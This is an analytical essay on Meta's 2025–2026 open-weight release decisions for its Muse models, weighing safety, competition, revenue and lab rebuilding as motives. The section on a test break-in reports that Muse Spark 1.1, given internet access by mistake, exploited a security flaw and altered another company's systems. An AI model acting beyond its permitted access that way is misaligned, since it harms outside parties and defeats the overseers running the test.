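According to Meta's transcript (2025), JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth raised the subject by asking whether Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and "even greater returns" on its infrastructure.

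Zuckerberg denied that it had, and said Meta would continue to publish some models and keep others private. He said some models were becoming so big that they were "just not practical for a lot of other people to use", and Meta would have to consider whether publishing one was useful or "really just primarily helping competitors". He also said that as AI approached "real superintelligence", there would be "a whole different set of safety concerns", which he had written about that morning. He repeated that Meta would remain a leader in open source but would not open everything, then immediately turned to the "massive amount of capital" it was investing.

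Size mattered in Zuckerberg's answer because the few organisations able to run a giant model are mostly large companies, so publishing one would help Meta's rivals and hardly anyone else. Size alone is no reason to withhold a model, since publishing one that nobody else can run does no harm. A year earlier, in the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg had argued that releasing a model gave away little because rivals would soon have something as good.

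He also said that models were already getting too big, but that the new safety concerns would come as superintelligence approached. By his account, then, the worry about competitors applied to Meta's next very large model, and the worry about safety perhaps only to a later one. Meta had a very large unreleased model at the time, Behemoth.

Since then, a model's size has had little influence on whether Meta releases it openly. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which is twice the size of the largest Llama it had published, but withheld those of Muse Ember, the smallest Muse model.

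Nobody on the call talked about selling access to models. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said she did not expect generative AI to bring in meaningful revenue in 2025 or 2026, though she was optimistic about later years. When an analyst asked whether Meta might let outside customers use its data centres, she said the company was "not really thinking about external use cases". Meta therefore had no model-access business to protect when Zuckerberg wrote the letter. But a company cannot take back published weights, so if it hopes to sell access in two years, it has a reason to be careful now.

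### Four explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | Which models stay closed | When Meta opens one | On what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Those that could do grave harm once someone removes their safeguards | After new tests or safeguards | Perhaps a ban on harmful uses; a user's income does not matter |
| Denying rivals the benefit of Meta's work | Those better than anything rivals have or can download | Once Meta has a better one, or someone else has published an equal | Limits on competitors, including on distillation |
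| Revenue from access | Those that customers will pay for, large or small | Once a better one is on sale, or nobody would pay for the old one | Free for most people, with a charge for companies that resell it |
| No competitive model during the rebuilding | All of them, until the lab has one worth showing | As soon as it has one | About as generous as Llama's |

Meta could have had all four reasons at once, or a different main reason in 2026 than in 2025.

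### The case for safety

At a Bloomberg conference on 4 June 2026, Wang explained why internal alerts about biological risks had kept the first Muse Spark closed. According to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026), he said Meta had many ways to reduce such risks in a product, but "it's much harder to do that when you open-source the model". He did not specify the hazards, according to Financial Express' *Alexandr Wang says Meta will offer AI health*.

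His reasoning is sound, and it also fits with Meta giving Spark Open extra safety training before release. If Meta had kept the Spark models closed in April for safety, it would probably have needed new safeguards before it could open one in October.

Meta's plans in April make this less convincing. On the day it launched Muse Spark, Meta already planned to release a version under an open source licence, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). It must have thought either that it could solve the biological problem or that the problem was not serious enough to prevent a release. Muse Spark 1.2, the version it eventually opened, was more capable than the one that had set off the alerts, so all else being equal it should have been harder to open. The extra training may have reduced the risk enough to allow a release, but confirming that would require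 the test results.

Safety is also a poor explanation for Ember, because Spark Open is much more capable and anyone can download it. Ember could still have some narrow dangerous ability, but nothing Meta has said about it suggests this.

### The delayed launch of Muse

Zuckerberg offered other evidence that Meta will delay products for safety. On 15 September 2026, during a debate about whether AI companies should slow down, he wrote on X that Meta had postponed Muse's launch by several months for more safety and security work, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

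Meta held back Muse, the personal assistant it launched that month, which ETV Bharat calls a model. Zuckerberg told the journalist Joanna Stern that Meta had a "quite good" version a few months earlier, but that he wanted to get "all the privacy and security parts" right before releasing it, according to a summary of the interview in Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*. Muse can connect to a person's email, calendar, health data and PayPal account, so the obvious dangers were that it would leak their messages or spend their money. These dangers are serious, but they have little to do with whether a stranger could use downloaded weights to make a weapon.

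The delay counts in Meta's favour, because Zuckerberg valued even a two-month lead so highly that, by his own reckoning, he gave up a lot by waiting. However, only Meta knows how good the earlier version was. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Wang said on 2 September that the improvements in Muse Spark 1.3 would be "really helpful" for personal agents. The assistant may therefore also have gained from waiting for a better model.

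Zuckerberg told Stern that the delay had been right for people and "the right thing for Meta". He is probably correct, because few people would keep using an assistant that had leaked their email. But that makes the delay limited evidence of how Meta would handle open weights. Customers punish a company whose assistant harms them, but the victims of a misused open model may never have dealt with Meta, and people may never find out which model the attacker used. Meta therefore has less commercial reason to be careful with open models.

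### The break-in during a test

On 5 August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta said that Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models, had set up the test wrongly and given the model internet access (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The model then exploited a security flaw in the other company's service. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts.

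The Information had reported the incident earlier that day. It identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said the model had altered the other company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Irregular replied that the model had not escaped from a sealed test environment or done anything technically sophisticated. It said the problem was the same one Anthropic had disclosed a week before.

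Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on the day it confirmed the break-in. Five days later it promised to release that model's weights, and Chan and Ortutay's article on Zuckerberg's essay mentioned the incident in its headline. A company that put safety first might have found out exactly what version 1.1 had done before promising to release its successor's weights.

Meta's decision to release Spark 1.2 could still have been a careful one. If the attack was as simple as Irregular said, models that anyone could already download might have managed it too, in which case publishing Spark 1.2 would have added little danger. Meta also took nine weeks to release the weights, longer than it had promised, and may have used the time to deal with what it learned. However, it promised the release while its investigation was still open.

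### Keeping Meta's work from rivals

Several parts of the record fit Zuckerberg's remark about helping competitors. Meta released the weights of Spark 1.2 only when it had two stronger models, three days after launching the second, Wonder. According to TechCentral.ie's paraphrase, Wang gave security and performance as reasons for keeping the best models closed. "Performance" could mean that Meta wants to keep an advantage over its rivals, or that its biggest models run badly on other people's machines.

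If Meta wanted to deny rivals the benefit, that would also explain Ember, which learned from Wonder Full. Glimmer's weights, by contrast, could reveal only what it had learned from Muse Spark.

It matters which rivals he meant, because companies with weaker models than Meta's would have gained more than OpenAI or Anthropic would. Those companies could have built on the first Muse Spark directly. Wang conceded in June that it was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models", so OpenAI and Anthropic had little to gain from copying its answers. Its weights might still have interested them, because the weights would have revealed the model's design, and Meta claimed to have found a much cheaper way to train.

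Meta's licence for Spark Open fits poorly with the competition explanation. It lets developers distil smaller models from Spark Open, as Financial Express notes, which a company anxious to keep its work from competitors would normally forbid. OpenAI could download the model and study it for free, since the commercial condition applies to companies that offer it to others. By October, though, Meta may have thought that competitors had little left to learn from Spark 1.2.

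### Pressure from Chinese open models

Meta withholds little from anyone by keeping its model closed once a rival has published an equally good one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, published GLM-5.3 a month later. AFP's *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports Meta's claim that Spark Open matches such models and sometimes beats them.

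In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) considers Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin. He writes that it and another new American model, Reflection's Beam, have roughly halved the gap with China. Excluding those two, he counts more than 20 Chinese open models better than the best Western one. On his view, developers could already get better models for free, so Meta gave up little by publishing Spark Open.

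Competition can also be a reason to open a model. Lambert points out that Reflection and Mistral had announced their new models' scores, but Meta published the weights of a better model before either of them published theirs. Meta gained the attention that goes to the best American open model. Nolan suggested in August that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness also gave it a political argument in Washington.

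This would explain why Meta opened the Spark model, which was behind its closed rivals, and kept Wonder closed, which Meta says can compete with them. A company that is behind has less to lose by giving its model away and needs allies more. However, Meta had planned an open version of Muse Spark since April, three months before Kimi K3 appeared, so the Chinese models did not give Meta the idea, though they may have sped up the release or led Meta to choose a larger model.

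### Revenue from selling access

In December 2025, four months before Muse Spark launched, people who knew Meta's plans told Bloomberg that the company might keep a model called Avocado closed and sell it. Axios identified Muse Spark as Avocado. Wang said the first biological warnings came early in the model's training, which could have been before or after those people discussed selling it.

Meta's spending had made income a more pressing concern. On the July 2025 call, it expected capital expenditure (mainly data centres and the equipment in them) of $66 billion to $72 billion that year. It spent $72.2 billion and expected to spend $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Observer. This spending gave Zuckerberg more reason to hold to his April 2024 condition that publishing a model must help Meta.

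At Meta's prices, API sales could pay for only a small part of its planned spending. At $4.25 per million output tokens, Meta would need to sell about 235 trillion to take in $1 billion, not counting charges for input, and that is less than 1% of its planned spending for the year. A million output tokens cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.8, $30 from GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 from Claude Fable 5, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The article also notes that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising, and quotes Zuckerberg's complaint that other labs' pricing has "very high margins". Meta seems to have wanted customers more than immediate profit, as one might expect of a late entrant.

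More of the money may come from Meta's own apps. The day after the July 2025 letter, a columnist in Advisor Perspectives wrote that its line about open source concerned safety but also mattered for Meta's business model. He argued that Meta had no established business selling AI to companies, so it would have to earn its return from consumers. Meta's assistant now has paying subscribers, and Zuckerberg plans to auction extra computing power to users. If anybody could run the same model elsewhere, Meta would find it harder to charge for subscriptions or extra computing power.

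The licence for Spark Open is the best evidence that money mattered. Its $20 million revenue limit for companies that sell access to the model protects Meta's API from cheaper competitors and gives Meta a chance to charge them. Financial Express also interpreted the limit as a way to stop cloud companies from profiting freely from Meta's research. The limit has no obvious safety purpose, because a small group planning an attack would be far below it, and it doesn't stop a rival from learning from the model.

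Revenue can also explain Meta's choices about Glimmer and Ember. Meta could hardly have charged much for Glimmer, because Google and Alibaba already gave away similar models. But it had found that customers who needed cheap, routine work, the kind Ember did, were worth pursuing. By October, Spark 1.2 was also hard to sell, because Spark 1.3 was better and cost the same.

The financial explanation is weaker for the first Muse Spark, released in April, because Meta didn't open its paid API until version 1.1, three months later. Meta may have been preparing a business when it released the first version, but it had hardly started.

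### Having nothing good enough to publish

Zuckerberg gave another reason in the August 2026 essay. "Now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running," he wrote, Meta would resume releasing some open source models. On this account, Meta had paused because it was rebuilding, and concerns about safety and profit may have played no part.

This explains the months before April 2026 well. After the failures of Llama 4 and Behemoth, Meta had no new general-purpose model worth publishing until Wang's team finished Muse Spark. Releasing a weak model would have drawn more bad reviews while Meta was trying to recruit researchers.

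But Meta did have a good model in April, Muse Spark, which Wang said in June had done better than the company expected. If the lack of a good model had been the only obstacle, Meta could have published the weights then. Instead it released three closed versions before Zuckerberg declared the lab up and running.

"Up and running" could also refer to having the people and procedures needed for an open release. Staff have to write the licence, help other companies run the model, and test what happens when an attacker retrains it. A new lab might sensibly launch its own product before doing this work. In that case, the rebuilding and the safety concerns would partly overlap as reasons for caution, because Meta could not judge the danger of an open release until it had staff to do the testing.

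Rebuilding cannot explain what Meta did afterwards. Wang called Spark 1.3 "very competitive with frontier models" when it appeared in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would release the weights. Meta then kept Wonder closed as well. If Meta had stopped releasing weights only because its models were poor, it would have gone back to releasing those of its best models, as it had with Llama.

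### Where the explanations agree, and what could separate them

Wonder is Meta's strongest series, so it is the one that attackers could do the most harm with, rivals could learn the most from, and customers are most likely to pay for. Whether Meta was motivated by safety, competition or revenue, it would be likely to keep Wonder closed. It would also be likely to open Glimmer, which is weaker, resembles models that others already give away, and would be hard to sell.

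The timing of Spark Open is just as ambiguous. Meta may have needed the nine weeks after its August promise for safety training, or it may have been waiting until Wonder was on sale, and both could easily be true.

Regulation may have given Meta other motives. The exemption in the EU's AI Act gives Meta a reason to open its smaller models, but little reason to open its best, which are more likely to count as systemic risks. In the United States, The Straits Times reported that officials told developers a planned voluntary testing scheme would not cover open-weight models. If so, a company that disliked outside testing would have had a reason to publish its weights.

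Meta's future releases could help show its motive. If it open-sources Spark 1.3 as soon as it has a better model to sell, without new safeguards or test results, competition or revenue would explain its caution better than safety. If it keeps an old model closed long after stronger ones are free to download, and publishes tests showing a remaining danger, safety would explain it better.

Meta's own documents could probably settle more of this question. The most useful would be its dated records of the biological alerts, including any test in which staff retrained Muse Spark to remove its refusals, and the messages in which executives decided to keep the weights private. If the decision came before the alerts, safety was at most a supporting reason. Sales forecasts from late 2025 would show how much income executives expected from a closed Avocado, and Meta's agreements with the companies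 that host Spark Open would show whether it charges them.

Comparing Wonder's test results with the safety criteria that Meta's board is to approve could show whether Wonder was too dangerous to release openly. If Wonder would have passed as an open model and Meta still kept the weights private, Meta must have had a reason other than safety.

Meta has promised to publish the full evaluation report on Spark Open and the retrospective on the break-in. The report could show whether Meta had tested the model against people retraining it before promising on 10 August to release the weights. The retrospective could show how much Meta knew by then about what Spark 1.1 had done. Meta's internal messages, forecasts and contracts would normally become public only through a lawsuit, an official investigation or a leak.
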